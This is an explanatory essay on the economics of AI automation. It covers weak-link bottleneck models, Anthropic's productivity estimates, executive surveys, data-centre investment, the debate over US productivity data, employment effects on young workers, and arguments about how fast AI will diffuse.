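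Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, assume that σ is 0.3. Every task is then a "weak link", because output stays finite even if machines do almost everything else infinitely well. If machines take over tasks that make up a share s of the economy's costs and do them with infinite productivity, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, so infinite productivity in software would raise output by 2% if σ were 0.5, and by less than 1% if σ were 0.3. Jones and Tonetti also consider cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely on a computer, and assume it makes up a third of the economy. Automating all of it would raise output by 19% (they give 18%).

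The table compares this formula with Amdahl's law for work that machines do instantly.

| Share automated | Output multiplied by: Amdahl's law | Output multiplied by: weak links, σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.05 |
| 33% | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.3 |
| 90% | 10 | 2.7 |
| 99% | 100 | 7.2 |
| 100% | no limit | no limit |

The weak-links figures are lower mainly because the calculation leaves displaced workers idle, whereas the architect in the Amdahl example uses the hours saved on drawings for other work. In *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation, how severe bottlenecks are depends on σ and on how quickly workers move to other work.

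In the example of cognitive work, output rises much more if displaced workers move to other jobs. Suppose the rest of the economy is half other labour and half capital. If the displaced workers doubled the labour in other jobs and were as good at them as the people already there, output would rise by about 48% instead of 19%. A programmer would need years to become an electrician, so the lower figure may be the better guide to the short run.

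Computing is an earlier case of weak links limiting growth. A desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet the US economy kept growing at about 2% a year, as Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) points out. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, illustrates why with the example of matrix inversion, which a computer can do very quickly, although a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

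Jones and Tonetti estimate that if machines had taken over no new tasks after 1950, at least 87% of the growth in American total factor productivity up to 2023 would not have happened. The 2% figure in their software example leaves out gains from automating new tasks because it holds the list of automated tasks fixed, yet the main use of better software may be to automate other work.

Their full model lets the list grow and lets automation speed up the research that produces more automation. In one scenario, machines improve at their tasks 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people do at theirs, as in American business since 1950. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than under constant growth. For the next 75 years, it makes almost no visible difference whether machines eventually take over every task or never manage the last 3%.

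In the other scenario, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need a person. Infinite income means that the model no longer describes an economy. This scenario also starts with growth of 4.2%, about twice the rate in the first scenario, so its dates are probably too early even if its logic is right.

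The historical measurements are shaky. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool what share of tasks machines had taken over in each period, which they call a "heroic measurement". When they halved the automation rates it produced, the estimated gap between how fast machines and people improve fell from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

Other economists accept that bottlenecks exist but think growth could still be explosive. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) argues that automating the last tasks removes the last bottlenecks, so anyone who believes full automation is possible will struggle to describe a future without explosive growth. It considers slow automation one of the more compelling objections, but unlikely to prevent explosive growth. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation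 advances fast enough.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the disagreement between the two camps to weak links. Consistent with this, a survey in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how fast AI would progress.

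### Jobs whose tasks depend on one another

Bottlenecks also exist within a single job. The economist Michael Kremer described production in which one bad step can ruin the whole, and named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure caused the space shuttle Challenger to break apart in 1986. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies this idea to AI by multiplying the quality levels of a job's tasks instead of adding them.

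Suppose a job has four tasks, a worker spends 10 hours a week on each at quality 1, and output is the product of the four qualities, which is 1. Now a machine takes over one task at the same quality, and the worker spends 13.3 hours on each of the other three. If quality rises in proportion to time, output becomes 1.33³, or about 2.4. Even a machine that did its task only half as well would raise output to 1.2. The assumption about quality is generous, since an editor given twice as long does not produce a book twice as good. But the example shows how partial automation can make a worker more valuable and raise their pay.

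Imas explains in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that a firm's incentives change when few tasks are left to automate. Suppose a worker costs $60,000 a year and automating a task costs $20,000. With two tasks left, automating one saves no salary, because the firm still needs somebody for the other. Automating both costs $40,000 and saves $60,000. A firm may therefore wait until AI can do both tasks and then automate them together, even if AI has been improving steadily. Gans and Goldfarb reach the same conclusion about timing.

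By this reasoning, ratings of how much of a job AI can do are a poor guide to who will lose work. Imas compares a management consultant, whose job combines seven or eight kinds of task, with a long-haul truck driver, who mostly drives. The consultant's job is rated higher, but one reliable self-driving system could replace the driver.

The time AI saves also depends on whether the steps it does are next to one another. Suppose a piece of work has ten steps of 6 minutes each, and every handover to an AI takes a person 4 minutes to explain and check. If the AI does every other step, the work takes 50 minutes instead of 60. If it does five steps in a row with one handover, the work takes 34 minutes, and if it does all ten with one handover, 4 minutes. Real checks take longer when there is more to check, but the saving still grows faster than the number of steps. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining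 Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this pattern. The steps people give to AI tend to be next to one another, and people use AI less in jobs where the suitable steps are scattered.

People can also learn to do one task by doing another. A lawyer may read every document in a case, even though AI could summarise them, because she needs to have read them to argue the case well. *Workflows and Automation* shows that automating the first few tasks in a group linked this way adds little or nothing to output, because people keep doing them by hand. Automating the rest adds more, because nobody then needs the practice.

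### Anthropic's estimate

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (November 2025) uses a sample of the company's records of conversations with Claude to estimate how much AI could add to American productivity. Claude estimated that the tasks in these conversations would have taken about 90 minutes on average without AI, and that its help cut this time by about 80%. Applied to the whole economy, these savings would raise annual labour productivity growth by 1.8 percentage points for a decade.

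In January 2026, Anthropic (2026) repeated the calculation with a million conversations and a million records from its API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software. It also tested the objections that Claude sometimes fails and that tasks within an occupation depend on one another. The table gives the extra growth in percentage points a year.

| Assumptions | Claude.ai conversations | API records |
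|---|---|---|
| Every task succeeds, σ = 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Failed tasks count against the saving, σ = 1 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Every task succeeds, tasks are complements (σ = 0.5) | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Failed tasks count, tasks are complements (σ = 0.5) | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Every task succeeds, tasks are substitutes (σ = 1.5) | 2.2 | 2.6 |

Counting failures lowers the first estimate for Claude.ai by one-third but the third estimate by only one-ninth, because how well AI does some tasks matters less once the tasks it doesn't touch limit the overall gain. Business use is more concentrated on a few tasks, mostly programming, so the estimate for business use depends more on σ.

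The starting figure of 1.8 assumes considerable flexibility. Suppose 10% of the work becomes five times faster. If tasks must be done in fixed proportions, Amdahl's law gives a gain of about 9%. At σ = 1, the gain is about 17%, because the economy does more of the tasks that have sped up. The 1.8 figure also assumes that bottlenecks occur only within occupations, so it leaves out cases such as a hospital clerk who works faster but still has to wait for a nurse.

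The cut-off for which tasks to count matters even more. Anthropic counted only tasks that appeared at least 200 times in the million conversations, and it chose that number because it reproduced the earlier estimate of 1.8 points a year. Counting every task that appeared at least 15 times would raise the result to about 5 points. The same conversations can therefore support estimates from below 1 point to about 5.

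All of these figures assume that the gains arrive over ten years and that firms invest in equipment to match. The method leaves out how quickly firms adopt AI and the time people spend on a task outside the conversation, such as checking a figure with a colleague, which probably makes the estimate too high. The calculation also assumes that models never improve on those used in the November 2025 conversations, but they improved within weeks, which would tend to make the estimate too low.

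The same report is more persuasive in its narrower claim that the number of tasks AI can do in a job is a poor measure of how much of the working day it can do. Claude handles only two of the nine tasks in a data entry worker's job, but one of them, reading and entering data, takes up most of the worker's time. It handles half of a microbiologist's tasks, but not the laboratory research that takes the longest.

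### From lines of code to engineers

AI can write most of a company's code and still speed up its work only modestly. In the February 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei guessed that AI sped up Anthropic's work by 15 to 20%, when it was already writing 90% of the company's code. With that speed-up, the same work takes 13 to 17% less time. Amodei cited Amdahl's law as the reason a company has to remove the remaining obstacles one by one.

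The table applies Amodei's stages to a hypothetical company whose engineers spend 30% of their time writing code and the rest on design, testing, setting up computers and writing memos.

| Stage | Engineers' time saved | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes 90% of the lines, and checking them uses up half the time saved | 13.5% | 1.16 |
| AI writes all the lines, and nobody needs to check them | 30% | 1.4 |
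| AI does 90% of all the work, from start to finish | 90% | 10 |
| AI does all of today's work | 100% | no limit from engineers' time |

Amodei expects demand for software engineers to fall by 90% at the highest level of automation. A tenfold speed-up would have that effect only if customers wanted no more software than before. If they wanted ten times as much at the lower price, companies would need as many engineers as they do now. Patel asked why there had not yet been a "renaissance of software", since so many people reported starting projects with AI. Amodei agreed that coding is only part of making a product and that such effects take time, but he expected them to come very fast.

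Even a large gain in software may be a poor guide to gains in other industries. The economist Benjamin Moll, cited in Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026), thinks AI insiders predict explosive growth because they extrapolate from their own industry to the whole economy. He compares them to the German industry insiders who warned in 2022 that losing Russian gas would cripple the country. Those insiders were wrong to treat gas as a weak link that nothing could replace, and the economy adapted better than they feared. The comparison therefore also counts against setting σ very low, at least once firms have had time to look for substitutes.

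## What has shown up in output and jobs so far

Models give different estimates of AI's effect on growth partly because there has been so little growth from AI to test them against. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives between November 2025 and January 2026, and most had seen no effect at their own firms, though more expected one within three years than had already seen one.

### What executives reported and expected

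| | Previous three years | Next three years |
|---|---|---|
| Executives who see no effect on productivity | 89% | 60% |
| Average effect on productivity | +0.29% | +1.4% |
| Executives who see no effect on employment | over 90% | 63% |
| Average effect on employment | about zero | −0.7% |

In the first version of the paper, Yotzov and colleagues wrote that over 80% of firms had seen no effect on either. That fits the later figures if it leaves out every firm that reported an effect on at least one of the two.

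The averages are rough because executives chose from five answers, such as a rise of less than 5% or of more than 5%, instead of giving a number. Yotzov and colleagues counted these two answers as 2.5% and 7.5%. For the next three years, 25% of executives expected a small rise in productivity and 12% a large one, which gives 0.25 × 2.5 + 0.12 × 7.5, or about 1.5%. The few who expected a fall bring the average down to 1.4%. If the executives who chose "more than 5%" expected a 15% rise, the average would be about 2.3%.

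American executives were the most optimistic about productivity, expecting it to rise by 2.3%, compared with 1.9% in Britain and 0.9% in Germany and Australia. They also expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 1.2%. This is the fairest figure to compare with the 0.5% rise that employees expected, because all of those employees were American, according to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026). British executives who expected job cuts thought about two-thirds of the reduction would come from reduced hiring.

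Executives know their firm's sales and payroll, and their year-ahead forecasts of both have usually been close. But they cannot observe how the firm would have done without AI. If sales per employee rose by 3% and AI contributed half a percentage point, an executive could honestly report no effect. Other executives may perceive gains that did not occur. In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) report another survey of American executives, in which measured productivity gains lagged behind the gains executives perceived.

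Even if executives answered accurately, their answers could not be combined into a forecast for a whole country. Yotzov and colleagues define productivity as sales per employee, so a firm that uses AI to win customers from a rival reports a gain, even though the economy as a whole may have gained nothing. Executives also cannot report on firms that do not exist yet, or foresee the jobs that appear when cheaper products leave customers with more to spend elsewhere.

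In July 2026, Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, gave the Chinese business news service Yicai a similar picture of firms. He thought perhaps 10% had worked out how to get large gains from AI and most had not really begun to use it. A third group had become less productive for now because they were paying people to figure out what to do with it.

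### Building AI and using it

Building data centres for AI can raise a country's output before anyone uses the AI. *The AI Boom’s Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) estimates how much this construction has added to the US economy.

Americans spend about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, on data centres and the computers and communications equipment that fill them. Some of that spending would have happened anyway, so Furman counts only the part above the 2015–2022 trend, which reached 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. He assumes that 75% of this extra spending pays for imports, which don't add to GDP because it measures what a country produces. When a company buys $100 million of servers from Taiwan, statisticians add $100 million to investment and subtract the same amount for imports. Subtracting the imports from the extra spending leaves American production worth about 0.3% of GDP.

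Furman then ran the extra spending through FRB/US, the Federal Reserve's model of the economy, which accounts for knock-on effects such as higher interest rates. The estimated effect on GDP was again about 0.3%, with unemployment 0.1 percentage points lower than otherwise. The rise in share prices that came with the boom also makes shareholders spend more. Including this extra spending raises the effect on GDP to about 0.6% and lowers unemployment by 0.3 points.

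With an import share of 60%, American production would account for 0.5% of GDP before any knock-on effects, and with a share of 90%, only 0.1%. Furman thinks the true share may be above 75%. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) adds that official statistics have no category for AI, so economists have to infer AI spending from broader ones. Still, Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) reached a similar conclusion about the first three quarters of 2025, finding that investment in AI and other information technology raised demand much more than it raised GDP.

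This boost would disappear if companies stopped building. In Furman's simulation, an end to the boom and the loss of the related stock market gains would take about half a percentage point off growth in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second. Any gains people have made by using AI would remain, but Furman left them out of the simulation, calling the signs of them "debatable and not large".

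### The dispute over American productivity

Gains from using AI should eventually raise labour productivity, or output per hour of work. The table's first three rows are Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco figures for the business sector, as reported in International Business Times' *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (2026). The last two rows are official figures that exclude farming, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* and Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026).

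| Period | Growth in output per hour, annual rate |
|---|---|
| 1996–2004 | 3.3% |
| 2005–2022 | 1.5% |
| Early 2023 to mid-2026 | 2.5% |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |
| Third quarter of 2026 alone | 3.6% |

The last figure, 3.6%, is how much output per hour would grow in a year if the quarter's rise of about 0.9% continued. Growth for the whole year was 2.1%, so the other three quarters must have averaged an annual rate of about 1.6%. Productivity growth often varies this much from quarter to quarter, so one good quarter is weak evidence of an effect from AI.

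The San Francisco Fed attributes 1.3 percentage points of the 2.5% growth rate since 2023 to investment and to heavier use of workers and equipment, nearly double what these contributed before. That increase accounts for roughly 0.6 points of the one-point rise in growth, and some of the investment was in AI. The other 0.4 points could include gains from people working more efficiently with AI, along with the effects of other changes.

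*America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the evidence is too thin to credit AI with US productivity gains. It suggests another cause, which a Chinese summary on the news site Huxiu explains in more detail: firms kept more staff than they needed during the pandemic, and as they later let staffing fall relative to output, output per hour rose without any new technology. This labour hoarding predicted which industries had gained, while none of six measures of AI exposure did so reliably.

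Even if productivity growth is only weakly linked to AI exposure, AI may have had an effect, because some exposed industries may hardly use it. Bick and colleagues found faster productivity growth where firms used AI more, although AI use may not have caused it. The timing is stronger evidence against a large role for AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, concludes that the pickup probably comes from factors at work before generative AI spread.

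Total factor productivity, which also accounts for machinery and other capital, grew by only 0.07% in the year to early 2026, according to a San Francisco Fed estimate cited in the CSIS analysis. The estimate is adjusted for how intensively firms used their workers and equipment. Fortune notes that labour productivity also grew faster than total factor productivity in the mid-1990s, several years before the full benefits of the internet appeared in the data. Firms may likewise still be on the downward part of the J-curve.

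Some economists do see AI's effects in the data. Imas changed position in March 2026, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, after statisticians revised the national figures sharply upwards. Furman told Yicai that AI had contributed perhaps half a percentage point in total since 2019, a period in which he reckons productivity grew by 2.1% a year, or about 14% altogether. His figure for AI is a judgement, but it is of the same order as the 0.29% that the executives' answers imply for three years.

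The dispute has consequences for the federal budget. In February 2026 the Congressional Budget Office began including gains from AI in its main forecast. According to the summary of the CSIS analysis, a difference of 0.1 percentage points in annual productivity growth changes the total ten-year deficit by about $300 billion.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

Jobs data contain stronger hints of AI's effects, at least for people starting their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll provider ADP to follow a fixed set of American firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month. They sorted occupations into five equal groups by how susceptible their tasks were to language models.

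Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers in the exposed jobs at the start, there were 89 at the end, 19% fewer than the 110 there would have been if these jobs had grown as fast as the others. Almost half of that gap comes from growth in less exposed work, though the 19% is easy to mistake for a fall in the number of jobs.

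Older workers had no comparable gap. Employment grew by 6% in the whole sample and by 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

Firms created the gap mainly by hiring fewer young people, and did not dismiss many more. The number of workers aged 22 to 25 is sensitive to hiring because people soon age out of the group. Around nine in ten of those who were in it in November 2022 were over 25 by June 2026. A firm that had stopped hiring at the start of that period would have had few workers of that age left by the end, even without dismissing anyone.

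There are good reasons to suspect that AI contributes to the gap. The gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% a year later, long after interest rates had peaked, and it remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms and computer occupations. Young workers' employment fell mostly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where AI mainly complements workers.

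But the gap shrinks after adjustment for education, and exposed and less exposed jobs had already followed different paths around the pandemic. The gap is also larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. The sample overrepresents large firms and includes only firms that stayed in it throughout. In a summary of the paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues add that estimates that account for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the method used. They present the results as descriptive and do not claim to have measured how much of the change AI caused.

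### Why studies of other countries disagree

The Banque de France found a similar pattern in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026). Since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in exposed occupations than in others, but total headcount has not visibly declined.

Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Canadian employers hired fewer young people in jobs with little exposure to AI as well as in more exposed jobs, whereas in the American data, less exposed jobs for the young grew. A weak job market could explain the fall in both kinds of job in Canada, but it does not easily explain why less exposed jobs grew in the United States while more exposed ones shrank.

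The newsletter *Faster, Please!* reports that a Danish study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard tracked 25,000 workers in late 2023 and early 2024 and found virtually no effect on wages, hours or employment. Yotzov and colleagues describe the study's estimates as near zero for both workers and workplaces as of 2024.

The Danish and American results could both be right. The Danish result covers a period when models were much weaker and fewer people used them, while the American gap was still widening in mid-2026. It also includes workers of all ages, among whom Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread losses either. A study that follows people in work cannot show what happens to graduates who never get a first job, though figures for whole workplaces could.

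Another approach is to compare firms that adopt AI with firms that don't, instead of comparing occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider this promising but point out that adopters already differ from other firms in other ways. Firms may also cut hiring because they expect AI to improve, before they have adopted much of it. Both groups would then hire less, and the comparison would miss the effect.

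Call centres are a simpler case, since most of the work is answering routine questions. Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) that employment worldwide was 5.3% below its peak of December 2023. The decline began in rich countries around the time AI chatbots spread, which is consistent with AI being a cause but does not rule out others. In the middle-income countries Revelio studied, half of the workers who left found other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Some countries have not followed the trend. The Philippine industry association says its call centres and business service firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (2026).

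### How a large effect disappears in an average

Suppose a country has 10 million workers, 200,000 of them in call centres. Over three years, AI eliminates a fifth of the call centre jobs, or 40,000, while the rest of the economy adds 300,000. Total employment rises by 260,000, or 2.6%, instead of 3%. If half of the displaced workers find other jobs that would not have existed without them, the rise is 2.8%. The national figure would not look unusual, even though one occupation had lost a fifth of its jobs. If the new jobs paid less, the employment count would be the same.

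Looking at the occupation separately helps only if the sample is large enough. A random survey of 50,000 workers in this country would include about 1,000 from call centres, and chance could easily make that number 6% too high or too low. If a tenth of them are aged 22 to 25, the survey would include only about 100 young call centre workers, with a margin of error of about 20%. The loss of a fifth of their jobs would be hard to distinguish from sampling error.

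ADP's payroll records avoid this problem because they cover millions of people, including enough young workers in each occupation to measure. But those people work for firms that chose ADP, so the national surveys represent the country better. This makes the difference between the two sets of results hard to resolve.

### Which effects are large enough to detect

Building AI has had the broadest effects so far. Share prices and employment are higher than they would have been without it, and people pay more for some goods whether or not they use AI. Carollo and colleagues report that demand from data centres has pushed up the price of memory chips, and that software prices have risen too, by enough to raise overall inflation. Using AI has probably affected employment much more narrowly, mainly among young people looking for a first job in exposed occupations.

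AI could be raising productivity modestly across the whole economy without anyone being able to prove it. In the Harvard survey, American workers spent 5.3% of their working hours using generative AI in August 2026. If AI made them 20% more productive in those hours, output per hour would be about 1% higher overall. If that gain had built up since ChatGPT came out, it would have added about 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Productivity growth varies far more than that from one quarter to the next, and the uncertainty about how much of it came from the end of labour hoarding is at least as large.

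A gain of 2 points a year would be much easier to detect. It would account for most of the growth in output per hour since early 2023, leaving almost none to be explained by investment and heavier use of resources. The San Francisco Fed attributes about half of the growth to those two factors.

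## Whether AI will spread faster than earlier technologies

Four years after ChatGPT came out, the effects of using AI are still hard to find in national statistics. AI may be spreading at about the pace of electricity, or a much faster change may have barely begun. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the largest effects to take decades. Amodei expects AI to spread faster than any earlier technology, though not instantly. Patel argues that people often blame slow diffusion when the models can't yet do the work.

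### Narayanan and Kapoor's speed limits

In their original essay of April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that each stage between a new method and its wide use has its own speed limit, so a breakthrough in methods does little to speed up the later stages. In the World Bank slides, Narayanan lists some of these limits: researchers crowd onto the same few ideas, a capable model is not yet a reliable product, users have to learn, and organisations, laws and norms have to change.

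Slow adoption can also slow invention. Narayanan argues that models have already learned what the internet can teach them and now have to learn by doing, which took self-driving cars decades. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss two reasons for the delay. Developers have to wait for data from real use, and people may not want a system tested on them while it still makes mistakes. An AI might not get good at settling insurance claims until insurers use a mediocre version. This limit hardly applies to mathematics, where a computer can supply the feedback, but it may apply to most other work.

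Narayanan and Kapoor's other main argument in AI as Normal Technology is that earlier technologies have already delivered much of the available gain, so the tasks AI speeds up are seldom the ones holding up everything else. Offices that adopt AI already have computers, databases and search engines.

None of this assumes that models will stop improving. Narayanan and Kapoor thought the surge of interest in their essay after GPT-5 disappointed people was misplaced, because their timetable doesn't depend on any one release. By the same reasoning, a breakthrough would not be evidence against it. Their position is consistent, but only evidence about adoption and its effects can test it, and that evidence arrives slowly.

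### Amodei's two curves

In the February 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei described two exponential curves, one for what models can do and another that lags behind it, for their spread through the economy. His main evidence was Anthropic's revenue, which grew from nothing to $100 million in 2023, then to $1 billion in 2024 and $9–10 billion in 2025.

Revenue is a better measure of spread than a count of users because it also rises when people use AI more intensively. But almost any successful product grows steeply from a tiny base, and $10 billion is roughly a hundredth of 1% of the world's output. Four more years of tenfold annual growth would bring revenue to $100 trillion, nearly the world's entire output. Amodei acknowledged that growth has to slow and guessed that it would begin to do so in 2026.

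He was more confident about the technology than about its spread. He had a hunch that "a country of geniuses in a data center", meaning a huge number of AI workers as able as Nobel Prize winners, was one to three years away, and he was 90% sure it would arrive within ten. He thought trillions of dollars in revenue would follow one or two years later, or possibly five.

That uncertainty affects how much computing Anthropic buys. The company has to reserve data centres a year or two in advance, and Amodei said it would go bankrupt if it bought enough computing for $1 trillion of revenue and earned $800 billion. So he does not buy as though revenue will keep growing tenfold. This makes his doubts about diffusion more credible than his general optimism, because acting on them would cost Anthropic money if they are wrong.

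### Patel's comparison with hiring

Patel called diffusion "cope", an excuse people make when a model can't do something. He pointed out that employers put up with the trouble of hiring people and pay them more than $50 trillion a year in wages. An obstacle that applies equally to people and AI cannot explain why firms choose people.

Patel's own company is a good example because it has no large bureaucracy that could explain slow adoption. He had tried for years to build tools that pick the best clips from an interview transcript, a task that involves only text. The models did "a seven-out-of-ten job", but he couldn't help them improve as he could an employee, so he kept hiring people. Amodei answered that a model can read in one session what would take a person days, and that programmers seldom complain that it is new to the company. Patel replied that programmers have a codebase for the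 model to read, and that he didn't know how many other jobs have anything similar.

Results on freelance work support Patel. Fable 5 produced acceptable work on only about 16% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Bureaucracy cannot explain the failures, because a client who commissions an animation, for example, needs only a finished file and has nothing to integrate.

Radiology is a harder case for Patel. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years. Narayanan's slides show that the profession is projected to grow for decades, and apparently no identified capability at which radiologists beat AI explains this growth. Patel could answer that radiologists do more than read scans, and that AI may lack some ability nobody has thought to test.

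The comparison with hiring also leaves out how much a society has already invested in employing people. A hospital that hires a radiologist relies on medical schools, licences, references, standard contracts and malpractice insurance. If the radiologist misses a tumour, the law has a procedure for deciding who pays. Employers are still making the equivalent investments for AI. And if Narayanan is right that AI has to learn by doing, slow diffusion would itself explain why AI lacks some of the abilities Patel finds missing, because few firms have let it try the work.

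### Computers and the internet at the same age

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, whose survey the Harvard tracker publishes, compared generative AI with two earlier technologies about three years after each reached the mass market. The table shows their rounded figures for American adults.

| Technology | Counted from | Adults using it about three years later |
|---|---|---|
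| Personal computer | IBM PC, 1981 | 20% |
| Internet | Opening to commercial traffic, 1995 | 30% |
| Generative AI | ChatGPT, 2022 | 55% |

The starting dates are debatable. Hobbyists and small businesses were buying Apple's computers in 1977, which would put the 20% in year seven. Comin and Mestieri date the internet to 1983, which would put the 30% in year 15. Generative AI could also be dated earlier, to 2017, when researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. By that count it took eight years to reach 55%. It remains ahead if one dates all three technologies from their early technical history or from a popular product. It falls behind only if one counts from the first AI research in the 1950s, and a fair comparison would then date the others much earlier too.

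The cost of trying each technology matters more. An IBM PC cost about $1,600 without a screen, or more than $5,000 in today's money, whereas ChatGPT was free and ran on devices people already had. Suppose 100 people would benefit from a technology by different amounts, spread evenly between nothing and $1,000 a year. If it costs $800 a year, 20 people adopt it and get $18,000 of benefit in total. If it is free, all 100 adopt it and get $50,000. Adoption is five times as high, but the benefit is less than three times as large because the extra users gain least. A 55% adoption rate is therefore weaker evidence of importance for a free chatbot than it would have been for computers in 1984.

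Bick, Blandin and Deming's original 2024 study found that generative AI had spread at work about as fast as the personal computer had, and that its faster overall spread came from use outside work. Narayanan's slides cite the study's estimates that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. If it saved a quarter of the time in those hours, productivity would rise by between 0.125% and 0.875%. The Harvard survey's figure for August 2026 was 5.3% of working hours, which suggests that use has grown since, though it is still low.

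A popular chart is much weaker evidence of speed. It shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months, far faster than Facebook, Netflix or Spotify. AI as Normal Technology objects that social networks are of little use until your friends join, that Spotify was invitation-only at first, and that Netflix started with few films and charged for them. ChatGPT then took about a year to gain its second 100 million users, so growth fell from 50 million a month to around 8 million. But Narayanan and Kapoor wrote the paper in 2025, and by mid-2026 almost a fifth of the world's working-age people used generative AI, so adoption had continued well beyond the curious people who signed up first.

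### Whether AI can install itself

Unlike electricity, AI can do some of the work of fitting itself into a firm. Factory owners waited decades for old buildings to wear out before they could arrange production around electric motors. In an office, the closest equivalent to those buildings is often old software, and AI can now rewrite software very quickly.

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, 2026) describes how one engineer supervising Claude took 11 days to move Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another. The old version had about 535,000 lines of code. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent in about three and a half months, producing more than 800,000 lines of new code. One engineer, backed by a team, did most of the work and estimated that the AI cost $120,000.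 The engineer thought the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two, which would make the rebuild three to seven times as fast.

Both companies belong to firms that sell AI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and such demonstrations can mislead. In May 2026 Google announced that its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues pointed out that the prompt was many thousands of lines long, that Google had not reported checking whether the agents copied existing code, and that it had released neither the code nor the records of the run. Bun and Copilot are better evidence because people use them, but rewriting software is an unusually suitable task for AI. The old program specifies exactly what the new one must do, and a computer can test whether the new one does it.

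For most firms, software is only part of the work of adopting AI. Suppose an insurer needs ten months to rewrite its old systems and ten more to agree on liability, get approvals and train its staff. If AI makes the rewriting five times as fast, the project takes 12 months instead of 20. A better model can save at most two more months unless the other steps change. AI can also draft contracts and training materials, but the other party still has to agree to the contract and staff still have to learn the material.

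The larger effect may be on which firms can afford such a project. A company that could never have paid a team of engineers for two years may well be able to pay $120,000. Cheaper integration could therefore bring in many firms that would not otherwise have started, even if it cuts the time each project takes by less than half.

### Medicine as the slow case

On 9 September 2026 the biotechnology company Insilico Medicine gave the first patient in a Phase 3 trial a dose of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that it found with AI. Phase 3 is the last and largest round of testing before a company asks for approval. In the company's announcement, *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3*, the lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well, which would be late 2029 or 2030. A stronger AI model can't shorten the wait much, because doctors have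 to watch how patients' lungs change.

Amodei accepts this kind of limit. He said Covid vaccines took a year and a half to reach everyone. In fact, most people in the poorest countries had not had a dose by then. His other example was polio, which health workers are still trying to eradicate more than half a century after the first vaccine. He regards polio as the hardest case and expects most uses of AI to spread faster.

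Suppose a new drug takes four years to discover and eight to test and approve. If AI made discovery instant, the total would fall from 12 years to eight. Halving the testing time would then save another four years, as much as instant discovery did. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) complain in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that people who correctly identify clinical trials as the bottleneck usually stop there. They ask whether simulated tests or different regulatory procedures could make trials faster.

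A long trial delays each drug but doesn't necessarily limit how many can be tested at once. If AI produced ten times as many good drug candidates, patients would get none of them for years and then get many, provided there were enough clinics and volunteers to test them all. AI could therefore take years to have any visible effect on medicine and then change it faster than it has ever changed before.

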